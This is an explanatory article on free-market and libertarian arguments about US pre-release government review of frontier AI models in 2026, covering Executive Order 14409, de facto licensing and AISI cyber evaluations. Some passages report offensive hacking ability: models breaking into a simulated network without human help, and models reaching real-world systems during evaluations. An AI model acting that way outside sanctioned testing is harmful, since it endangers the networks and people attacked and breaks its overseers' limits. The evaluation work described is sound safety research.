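# Market-based and libertarian objections to government pre-deployment review of AI

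## What pre-deployment review is and why free-market thinkers distrust it

In pre-deployment review, a government or someone acting for it examines an artificial intelligence (AI) model before the developer releases it. The practice became a prominent issue in American politics in April 2026, when the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find and exploit security holes across the digital economy, but did not release it to the public. On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which required federal agencies to design a voluntary review system. Free-market and libertarian writers had argued against government approval of AI models since at least 2023. Several of them now hold that the voluntary system is in effect a licensing system, while others like parts of it. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a release and who may stop one.

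### Frontier models and their release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability yet reached. Because it is general-purpose, the same model can draft a contract, write software and look for weaknesses in a hospital's network, and its developer cannot list in advance everything customers will do with it.

Anthropic and OpenAI host their frontier models on computers they control, and customers send requests over the internet. Releasing a hosted model means opening that service, and the company can later refuse some requests, tighten the safeguards or shut the service down. Anthropic shut down Claude Fable, the public offshoot of Mythos, in June 2026. Scholars at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, say the model disappeared for weeks and came back with new guardrails.

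With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters. Anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines, and nobody can recall the copies. Review before release is therefore the last chance to act on an open-weight model, whereas a hosted model can still be acted on after release. Both supporters and critics of review can use this point. Daniel Castro, in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, observes that open-weight models from abroad will be online whatever Washington requires of American firms.

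Release also comes in stages. A developer usually runs a new model inside the company first, then lets selected outsiders use it (the "trusted partners" of the 2026 debate), and only then opens it to everyone. Mythos at first went only to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, which used it to repair their defences. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubts that public release is the right point for a barrier. She told a reporter, in an article that the advocacy group Encode reprinted, that many of the worst risks come from what companies do with their models internally, and that a barrier to release would make outside experts wait longer to see the models.

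### Four forms of review

"Review" covers arrangements that differ greatly in force. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form | Who decides on release | On what standard | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The developer | Whatever the developer and the testers agree to measure | Nothing in law, whether the developer refuses the test or ignores its result |
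| Notice with a waiting period | The developer, once the period has run | A rule on which models need notice, with no test of safety | A penalty for releasing without notice; officials who object need a court or some other legal power to stop the release |
| Temporary hold | An official, for a limited time | A particular danger that the official must identify | Release during the hold breaks the law; the hold ends on its date unless the official renews it or a court lifts it sooner |
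| Licensing | A licensing authority | Proof from the developer that the model meets a safety requirement | No release until the developer changes the model or wins an appeal |

Forms of review differ in what happens when the agency does nothing. Under a notice rule, the developer can release the model. Large American mergers work roughly this way. The companies file, wait (normally thirty days) and close the deal unless the government asks for more information or sues. Under a licence, the developer can't release the model without approval, so a slow or frightened official who would only be a nuisance under a notice rule can block the release by doing nothing.

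The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, already has voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press. No American statute provides for a temporary hold on AI models, but something close to one happened in June 2026. The Commerce Department put an export restriction on Mythos and Fable on June 12 and lifted it on June 30, according to *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026).

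No licensing proposal has yet become law. The policy paper *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) raised the licensing of deployment "and potentially the development" of frontier AI as one way to enforce safety standards, but also warned of overregulation. That year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for a licensing agency. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, floated approval of new models "just like an FDA [Food and Drug Administration] drug". In August, Sexton (2026) argued in *Check Before Launch* that vetting should be mandatory, since the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology.

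The table omits de facto licensing because no legislature enacts it. Under de facto licensing, no law requires permission, but firms do not dare release AI systems without it. The main factual dispute among the critics is whether Trump's 2026 order produced this situation.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

The review provisions make up section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Trump gave the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days to do the work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and code-breaking, acts for the War Department. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

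Under section 3(a), these officials must build a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and must set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials. They share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini expect the process to run as a classified intelligence function, without public rulemaking. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall outside it.

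Under the voluntary framework in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer and the government can also work together to choose the trusted partners who get the model early.

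The 30-day period ends at the planned release to "other trusted partners", which may come well before general release. The section sets no deadline for officials to decide on coverage, no rule for choosing partners, and no procedure for when the developer and government disagree about a partner. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, examined a leaked draft with the same structure and a 90-day window. They conceded that the choice of partners "hands officials a lever to pick winners and losers", since firms left off the list may be less ready for new kinds of attack.

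There is also no standard a model must meet for the government to be content with its release. The threshold in section 3(a) only determines which models the government would like to see, and the section gives it no power to stop a release.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot derive such a requirement from that section, but section 5(a) expressly preserves each agency's existing legal authority, which would include the power to control exports. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A developer whose model sat with the NSA for 50 days could complain that the review exceeded the 30 days set in the order, but could not sue on the order itself.

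On paper, Trump's order set up voluntary testing with a suggested waiting period. The agencies finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the public still could not see it, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that it was still unpublished on 13 October. By then, a coalition of left and right had asked for its publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that most open-source developers had not received the preview that larger firms had.

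### Liberty and the rule of law

Some objections concern the kind of power that review gives officials, however well they use it. Their classic source is the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a free government binds itself by rules fixed and announced beforehand, so that people can foresee how it will use force and plan around it. He contrasted such rules with commands, by which an official decides case by case what a particular person must do. A highway code is a set of rules in this sense, while orders telling each driver where to go are commands. By that standard, even someone who thinks 30 days is too long could tolerate a published rule that any model above a known score must wait 30 days, but a secret threshold would be unacceptable because developers cannot tell in advance whether it applies to them. Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise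 Institute (AEI), makes this complaint about 2026, arguing that the freedom to release now depends on "standards devised in secret and enforced through discretionary executive power".

Hayek's demand for general rules is hard to meet when technology changes every few months. *AI's Future*, a 2023 Law & Liberty essay against Altman's proposal, argues that a detailed AI safety code would soon be out of date, while a vague standard would last only because it leaves the real decision to the regulator. Publishing the standard only partly answers this objection, so anyone who wants review under general rules needs a fuller answer.

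In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman distinguished licensure from two milder measures that people confuse with it. Under registration, practitioners of a trade must put their names on a list. Under certification, an authority vouches for some practitioners, but customers remain free to hire the rest. Under licensure, nobody may practise without the authority's permission. Friedman argued that a certificate already gives people most of what they want from a licence. He thought licensure survives because established practitioners, who care about it far more than any one customer does, get control of it and use it to keep newcomers out. A government test of AI models with published results resembles certification, but it becomes licensure if a model must pass before release.

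Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for "permissionless innovation", the principle that most American critics cite by name. It means that people may try new technology by default and that the law deals with harms as they appear. R Street's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises the principle as allowing an exception when a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. That exception could be broad, because a supporter of review can accept Thierer's principle and still argue that a machine that breaks into hospital networks is such a threat. Their disagreement would then be about evidence. Thierer's second argument, which does not depend on the size of the threat, is that AI models produce expression and that American constitutional law sets an especially high bar for prior restraint, meaning a government ban on expression before it takes place.

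### Results

The other objections would apply even if officials were perfectly lawful and fair. They are that review takes time and money, that reviewers make mistakes, and that the burden falls hardest on small firms. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), also written for AEI, relies almost entirely on such claims. Lyons asks how a government programme could certify models as safe if developers with full access to their own models cannot predict how they will fail. He expects review to create "a false sense of security" and to impose compliance costs that Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb but a start-up cannot. Castro, whose Center for Data Innovation is a technology policy think tank, also objects to the mismatch in speed, since model development takes months and federal safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years.

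Someone can hold either family of objections without the other. If the NSA could judge any model correctly in an afternoon, at no cost, by a secret method and with no appeal, Lyons would have little left to object to, but Rinehart would object as much as before. If Congress instead passed a statute modelled on drug approval, with published criteria, written reasons and a right to appeal, it would answer much of the rule-of-law complaint. The delay and expense would remain and would probably grow, because hearings and appeals take time. The Cato scholars come close to this position. They regard drug-style approval as deeply flawed and undesirable for AI, but they rank the present informal system below it because a formal licensing body at least has to explain its decisions.

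The two families of objection also require different evidence. Figures on delays and missed dangers are relevant to the objection from results but not to Hayek's. Publishing the framework would partly answer Hayek's objection, but it would not make reviewers more competent.

### What the critics of 2026 oppose, and what they accept

Thierer opposes pre-approval in principle because it breaks with an American approach to computing that he calls "much more ex-post and responsive in character", meaning that the law acts after harm occurs. In his 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, however, he asked Congress to act promptly on a national framework. Lyons would leave the matter to lawsuits, industry standards and developers' own caution, and cites Anthropic's handling of Mythos as proof that no mandate was necessary. The scholars at Cato, a libertarian institute, want Congress to replace the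 order with a regime bound by statute and limited to significant risks.

Among these free-market thinkers, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics is the friendliest to Trump's AI order. His *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) praises Trump's rejection of mandatory licensing but warns that a review built on classified benchmarks "can grow teeth later".

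Several critics accept voluntary testing by CAISI or want more of it. Castro asks Congress to increase CAISI's funding, which Sexton puts at $15 million. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, thinks that laboratory tests of a general-purpose technology can reveal only a limited amount and that government approval would give people a false sense of security. He still supports the CAISI agreements because officials may know things about foreign adversaries that companies do not.

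Dean Ball is harder to place. He helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and has since announced a move to OpenAI|

Dean Ball announced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that he was joining the company, so he now has an employer with a stake in the outcome. He thinks the catastrophic risks are real and that the administration is right to want something done. In early May, Ball and Frazier (2026) proposed in *Kicking the Tires* that developers voluntarily submit models to CAISI two or three weeks before release. By late June, in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he was calling the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The two positions are more consistent than they seem, because the May proposal relied on a civilian body and on evaluations that the public could read, whereas the order put a classified process under the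 NSA. Ball would now have the government certify private auditors, who would examine companies more than their individual models. He is open to making certification compulsory for the largest developers.

His co-author in May, Kevin Frazier, took the opposite view. Frazier is a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute and an adjunct research fellow at Cato. He and Rozenshtein judged the draft order worthwhile despite its drawbacks. They argued that without a settled process, officials would still get access to frontier models, but through back channels and on terms set case by case.

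## The case for government review before release

The modern case for review dates from 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They worried that dangerous abilities could appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers would struggle to keep a released model from doing harm, and that copies would spread quickly. They argued mostly from forecasts, but supporters now also have test results and a clearer idea of what officials and defenders could do with early access. Some of the argument's premises support letting officials examine a model but not letting them block its release.

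### Harm to people outside the deal

Customers who dislike a product can stop paying for it, and the fear of losing them keeps sellers careful. Most people hurt by a cyberattack on a hospital have never bought an AI subscription, so they cannot put this pressure on a developer whose model helped the attacker break in.

Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a model a month sooner is worth $100 million to its developer but adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of $500 billion in damage to other people. The expected damage is $500 million, five times the gain. A developer that considers only its own gains and losses will still release early unless something makes it treat the damage as its own cost.

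Courts could hold AI developers responsible for harm to outsiders, so an economist can accept that such harm is a problem and still prefer lawsuits to government inspection before release, as many free-market critics do. Harm to outsiders favours inspection only where the developer could never pay for the damage or where money would be no remedy.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Compensating the victims of an epidemic doesn't end it. In its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), Anthropic wants governments to concentrate on biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse. It chose these risks because the potential harm is "severe, difficult to reverse" and plausible in the near term.

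A developer can withdraw a hosted model after release, but nobody can recall weights that have been published or stolen. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Anthropic withdrew its two newest hosted models within hours of receiving a government letter in June.

Supporters of waiting argue that if officials hold back a harmless model for three weeks, everyone loses only three weeks, whereas a developer who publishes the weights of a dangerous model cannot undo the mistake. But delay alone does not make a dangerous model safer, so the wait is useful only if somebody learns from it or uses it to prepare.

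Waiting also helps only for a limited time, because other developers catch up. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months a year earlier. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* adds that users can easily get round the safeguards on open models, since no company controls access to them. AISI warned that its figures covered advances up to February 2026 and did not predict how soon open models would match the larger jumps that followed.

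Supporters of review can take these figures to mean that by the following year anyone will be able to run a model as capable as the best closed one, without safeguards, so defenders should see the closed model as early as possible. The figures also strengthen Castro's point about models from abroad, since American review can give defenders extra months but probably not years.

### What developers know, and why they hurry

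Developers usually run a model inside the company for weeks before it goes on sale. Buyers see an announcement and some test scores. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that until recently governments, like buyers, heard about a new model when the company announced it, unless the company chose to tell them sooner. Even developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes after releasing it.

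When buyers know less about a model than its developers do, the usual remedy is to give buyers more information. If officials test the model and publish the results, buyers can decide for themselves, which is close to what Friedman called certification. The gap in knowledge does not by itself justify letting officials block a release.

Competition between developers is a better reason to make review mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that a laboratory taking part in voluntary review "ships later than one that doesn't". A developer might be willing to wait if its rivals did too, but it has a reason to skip review if they don't. A rule that binds all developers keeps the careful ones from falling behind, at least within one country. Competition between countries is a reason against review. When Trump put off signing the order in May, he said he did not want to get in the way of America's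 lead over China.

Lyons stresses that Anthropic held back Mythos without any mandate, and critics can fairly cite this as evidence that competition doesn't compel every firm to release everything at once. Supporters can answer that this was one firm's decision about one model, and that a rival less worried about hacking could have taken its customers.

### What officials and defenders can do with an early look

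Government has some of the knowledge needed to judge a model. In the article that Encode reprinted, Chilson mentioned what officials know about foreign adversaries and about the government's own systems. A developer can't easily test whether its model would find a weakness in a Treasury database it has never seen, but officials with access to the model can.

Government agencies can assess a model without having any power over its release. Secrecy also has drawbacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres as independent assessors.

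Early access also gives defenders time to make repairs. A software maker can use a new model to find and fix flaws in its products, and send out an update before criminals have the same tool. Helen Toner said that it "obviously would have been better" for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks, to have had Mythos early and to be coordinating the defence of critical infrastructure.

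So far the repairs seem to be going well. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

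It would be rash to credit review with this, because Anthropic itself chose the first users of Mythos, and attackers may have been slow. Horne expects an "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, Horne's colleague at the NCSC, thinks AI favours attackers because they can use it more freely than defenders can. If Chismon is right, a head start for defenders matters more, but a short one may not be enough.

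The same article reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Inspectors who wait until the planned release date will miss accidents like these, which is consistent with Toner's warning that much of the danger lies in how companies use their models internally.

### The evidence that moved opinion in 2026

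Claude Mythos Preview changed the debate in April. It found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The same month, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network where the testers had deliberately left a way in.

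AISI was already revising its forecasts upwards. It tracks a "time horizon", the length of the security tasks that models can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time, at 80 per cent reliability, was 4.7 months, or nearly six times a year. Newer models then exceeded the projections, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes.

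In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months.

The December results came from Zero Energy, AISI's simulation of the network of an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed its design. This time the testers did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models still broke in on every completed run, without human help. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

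| Model | Successful runs | Median time to succeed | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed; an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (released in July) | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models did original security research, testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks.

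The conditions helped the models in some ways. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, and no security team was monitoring the network or responding to attacks. A set-up mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers intended, but no login credentials. The network was smaller than most corporate networks, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes these limits and AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

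For a decision about release, the most important limitation of AISI's test is that the models lacked safeguards. AISI measured what the models can do, but a reviewer would also need to know what a customer can get them to do. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on high-risk security work and extra vetting for people who want broader access. The test therefore shows how much now depends on those safeguards holding and on nobody stealing the weights, not that the launch was a mistake.

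Constantin reports that the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place between 10 and 13 November. OpenAI published the model's system card, its report on abilities and risks, on 17 November. So a government body examined a frontier model before release in four days, with the company's cooperation. This is evidence that review need not take months, though the network took five months to build and the models beat it the first time it was used.

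Defenders in general heard about the result only on 1 December, about two weeks after launch. The NCSC titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber ability, the top level of its own scale, and AISI's results supported the rating. The December test is therefore not an example of officials catching something that a developer had missed.

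Unlike in 2023, supporters of review now have evidence of dangerous cyber abilities. They can also choose models for review by ability, whereas early proposals mostly relied on the computing power used in training. Belfield agreed that ability would be a better criterion but defended computing power as a stand-in because a model's abilities weren't known until late. Executive Order 14409 selects models by measured cyber ability. Anthropic's framework still starts with a computing threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, but it acknowledges that a threshold based on ability may be needed later as dangerous models get cheaper to train.

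### Access without a veto

At a minimum, supporters of review ask for early access. Ball and Frazier proposed a voluntary "kick the tires" period in which CAISI would see a model two or three weeks before release, and the developer would still decide whether to release it. Supporting this requires believing only that officials know things developers don't and that defenders can use a head start. Toner similarly would rather bring officials in as advisers before release than give them a veto.

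Frazier and Rozenshtein add a political argument that does not depend on how dangerous today's models are. They expect that somebody will eventually use a frontier model in a serious attack, and that a White House with no procedure will then invent one under pressure, which they call "a recipe for overreach". They also think that large companies will hesitate to adopt new models if they can't tell what risks come with them. On this view, people who dislike regulation should want a modest procedure now.

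The events of June only partly support this. Officials did improvise, but ten days earlier Trump had signed an order setting up a procedure, which the agencies were still designing. It is unclear whether a working procedure would have restrained them.

Days before the cancelled signing in May, Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and more than 60 allies in Trump's MAGA movement urged the president to require testing of advanced models rather than settle for a voluntary scheme. Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute the request to the movement's deep suspicion of Silicon Valley. Suspicion is a sensible reason to prefer compulsory tests, since a company with something to hide is the most likely to decline a voluntary one. Competition between developers is another reason. But a company could be required to take a test without being required to pass it, and neither reason settles who should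 decide about release once the results are in.

### Delay

A power to delay release needs more justification. The danger must be hard to reverse, and someone must have useful work to do during the delay. Computer security meets both conditions fairly well. Software makers can repair the flaws the model has found, and the reason for the delay weakens as they finish.

The open-weight gap suggests how long a delay could be useful. If a comparable open model will appear in four to seven months, holding an American one back for longer protects nobody and denies most defenders a tool that attackers will soon have. The 30 days in Executive Order 14409 and the 90 days in the leaked draft are both comfortably shorter than that, though both periods were voluntary.

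### A power to forbid

To justify forbidding a release outright, supporters need to identify a danger that waiting won't remove. Biological risk is a better example than hacking, because a software update can't protect people from a new virus. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei observes that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the catastrophe could be much worse.

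The case for a veto is strongest for biology, but the best evidence from 2026 concerns hacking, where a delay would provide most of the benefit. Amodei himself says only that biological risks "may soon follow". Testing under Executive Order 14409 measures only cyber ability, so it would not detect biological risks.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still argues for the veto. His essay of 10 June 2026 went far beyond anything then under serious consideration in Washington, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). It was also a change from 2025, when Anthropic supported laws that made developers publish their safety procedures and report incidents. Amodei feared then that stricter rules, written too early, would miss the real dangers. He accepts what he calls the Hayekian point, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions.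 Drawing on his experience with Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, he writes that when a list of requirements is rigid, the ones that hardly matter can easily consume 95 per cent of the effort.

Mythos persuaded him that the dangers were now definite enough for binding rules. He compares frontier models to aeroplanes and wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would have to test any model above a computing-power threshold for the four dangers in Anthropic's framework. The government could block or reverse a release if these risks were unacceptable, but not because of any other danger. The law would also have to guard against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

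Anthropic's framework is milder than the comparison with aeroplanes suggests. It covers only developers with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in research spending. Developers would not need permission before each release. An agency would act when it found one of a few listed violations, such as a missing evaluation, an evaluator with too little time or access, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk. It could then seek fines, restrictions on models already in use, or a ban on further releases until the developer had fixed the problem.

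Anthropic offers lawmakers several ways to limit the agency. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, though it could take temporary measures in an emergency. It would hold equally capable models to the same standard. It might also lose the right to act on its own assessment of risk, so that it could act only on the listed violations.

That last limit conflicts with a main reason for involving the government. Suppose the NSA knows of a secret weakness that a new model could exploit, and the outside evaluator does not. An agency forbidden to act on its own assessment could not intervene. Anthropic hopes that a government body might eventually do the evaluating itself, which would avoid this problem, but the same officials would then both make the finding and act on it. Anyone designing a veto has to choose between letting officials act on secret information and requiring them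 to disclose their reasons.

Amodei's company would be subject to these rules, and Axios expected critics to accuse it of locking in its own dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. His motives don't settle whether he is right. Two days after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the company had refused to fix a serious hole in one model's safeguards or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the hole was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws. Either way, the government had found a way to stop a frontier model without a third-party assessment, a published standard or a hearing, which Rozenshtein remarks was presumably not what Amodei intended.

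## How voluntary review becomes hard to refuse

Anthropic received a formal order in June. Two weeks later, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, and OpenAI agreed. Critics who say that the United States now licenses AI models without a licensing law are mostly referring to requests like this one. They argue that a federal request can restrain a developer about as firmly as an order, and that it leaves the developer with no decision to appeal.

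### Why developers comply

Frontier developers depend on the government in several ways. OpenAI has a contract to supply AI for the Defense Department's classified systems. The big developers serve customers abroad and employ foreign staff, so an export restriction can force them to withdraw a hosted model altogether. They also release models so often that they will soon deal with the same officials over the next one.

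Suppose that waiting two weeks would cost a developer $40 million and that an export restriction would cost it $2 billion. The developer is better off waiting if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of a restriction by more than 2 percentage points. Nobody has to threaten the developer. The official who made the request may not intend to punish a refusal, but the developer can't be sure of that.

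Requests are also easier for officials. To forbid a release, an official would have to find the legal authority, put the decision in writing and perhaps defend it in court, but a request takes only a phone call. If the developer agrees, the official can truthfully say that the company chose its own release date. American courts have sometimes treated informal threats as unlawful coercion, but a developer would have to prove that there was a threat and sue people whose goodwill it needs.

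In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, Conner calls the export order against Anthropic "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". A source close to the talks on the government's review framework described the incentive more gently in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), saying the framework relies on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces".

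The theory is hard to test because a developer that accepts review out of fear behaves like one that accepts it willingly. A willing developer might accept review because officials know things it doesn't, or because it wants to share the blame if something goes wrong. The best evidence would be a developer that refused a request and suffered for it. Anthropic may be an example, since by Sacks's account it had refused to fix or withdraw a model before the order came. But the Cato Institute scholars report that, according to Anthropic, officials had helped test the model and given assurances that it was safe. If so, Anthropic had cooperated and got the order anyway. Other developers could take either account as a reason to stay on good terms with the White House.

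The next best evidence is a developer saying it wanted to do one thing and then doing what officials asked instead. OpenAI did this in June, three weeks after Trump signed the order meant to settle how developers and officials deal with each other.

### The cancelled signing and the shorter window

Most of the May draft concerned the government's own defences. It would have tightened security on federal networks, expanded the hiring of cybersecurity staff and set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. One section covered the voluntary review of models, which would have given the government up to 90 days of access to a model before it went to other trusted partners.

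The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing on 21 May, with a day's notice. It cancelled the event about three hours before the start, when some executives were already in the air. Sacks, who had left his White House post, had phoned the president that morning. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, he passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could harden into de facto licensing, slow American developers and hand China the lead. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against the draft. A faction that reportedly included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Trump to sign.

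Twelve days later, Trump signed a nearly identical order that cut the 90 days to 30. Its disclaimer of any mandatory licensing is often cited as its main safeguard. The May draft also had such a disclaimer, so Sacks had objected to a text that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, presumably because he doubted the disclaimer would prevent it.

Shortening the review window from 90 days to 30 reduces the burden. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson's observation that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all six had been covered models and each had stayed with the government for the full window, officials would have had about six under review at once with a 90-day window and about two with a 30-day window. But this assumes that officials finish on time, and the order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered. A developer that asks and gets no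 answer can release the model anyway or keep waiting. If it fears offending the officials, it will probably wait, and the 30-day window doesn't limit how long that takes.

Senator Bernie Sanders said that the June order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. Thierer saw it as a win for the "military-industrial complex" and a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". He also feared that such an open-ended order would give officials ways to influence matters well beyond security, including what models may say. The order requires nothing of developers, which was Sanders's focus, while Thierer was concerned with what officials might do with the relationship it created.

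The cancelled signing is also some evidence against the claim that companies can't refuse, since a few well-connected people stopped a presidential order in a morning. But they were objecting to a general policy before it applied to anyone. A single developer with a finished model and a launch date is in a weaker position.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 in late June. Two White House bodies, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Cyber Director's office, asked it to stagger the release so the government could test the model's security first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Altman discussed the model with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, on 24 June. Two days later OpenAI opened a limited preview. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to start with 20 partners, and that Altman told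 employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

OpenAI was openly reluctant. Altman called the preview "bad news" when he announced it on social media, and the company said in a statement carried by The Journal that such a process should not become "the long-term default". CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told reporters that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the model went on general release on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

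The White House rejects this description. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official pointed to the disclaimer in Trump's order and said that all testing and meetings were voluntary. Tom's Hardware, however, cites a single unnamed source who claimed that officials had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since officials can deny having any power to approve a release and still make clear that they would like the company to wait.

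OpenAI's own safety standard doesn't explain the delay. The company said that Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6, had not reached the "Critical" level for cyber ability (Fortune, 2026). Officials may have had good reasons, but they published no standard that the model had failed in June or met by July.

Conner is certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic, which seems likely. But Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of the same treatment can't explain all of OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI also pointed out that everyone was working without the standards Trump's order had called for, which officials were still writing.

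Even so, the GPT-5.6 case fits the definition of de facto licensing fairly well. OpenAI wanted to release the model to everyone and no law stopped it, but it waited until officials were satisfied. The order's 30-day limit would not have helped, because customers waited during the later stage, between release to trusted partners and release to the general public, and the order sets no limit on that stage.

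### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and the White House said it was talking to "many more" companies. On 4 August, the White House showed the framework to industry staff at a series of meetings. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies present agreed to the arrangement, though its text was not public.

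Keeping the tests secret is obviously justified, because a published hacking benchmark could help hackers and would let developers train their models to the test. These reasons don't justify withholding the whole framework. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, notes that officials classified the benchmarks and thresholds but chose to withhold the framework itself without classifying it.

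Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from attendees of the August briefings who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the government must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log their access. Several officials take part in the review, and no single office is in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to sell.

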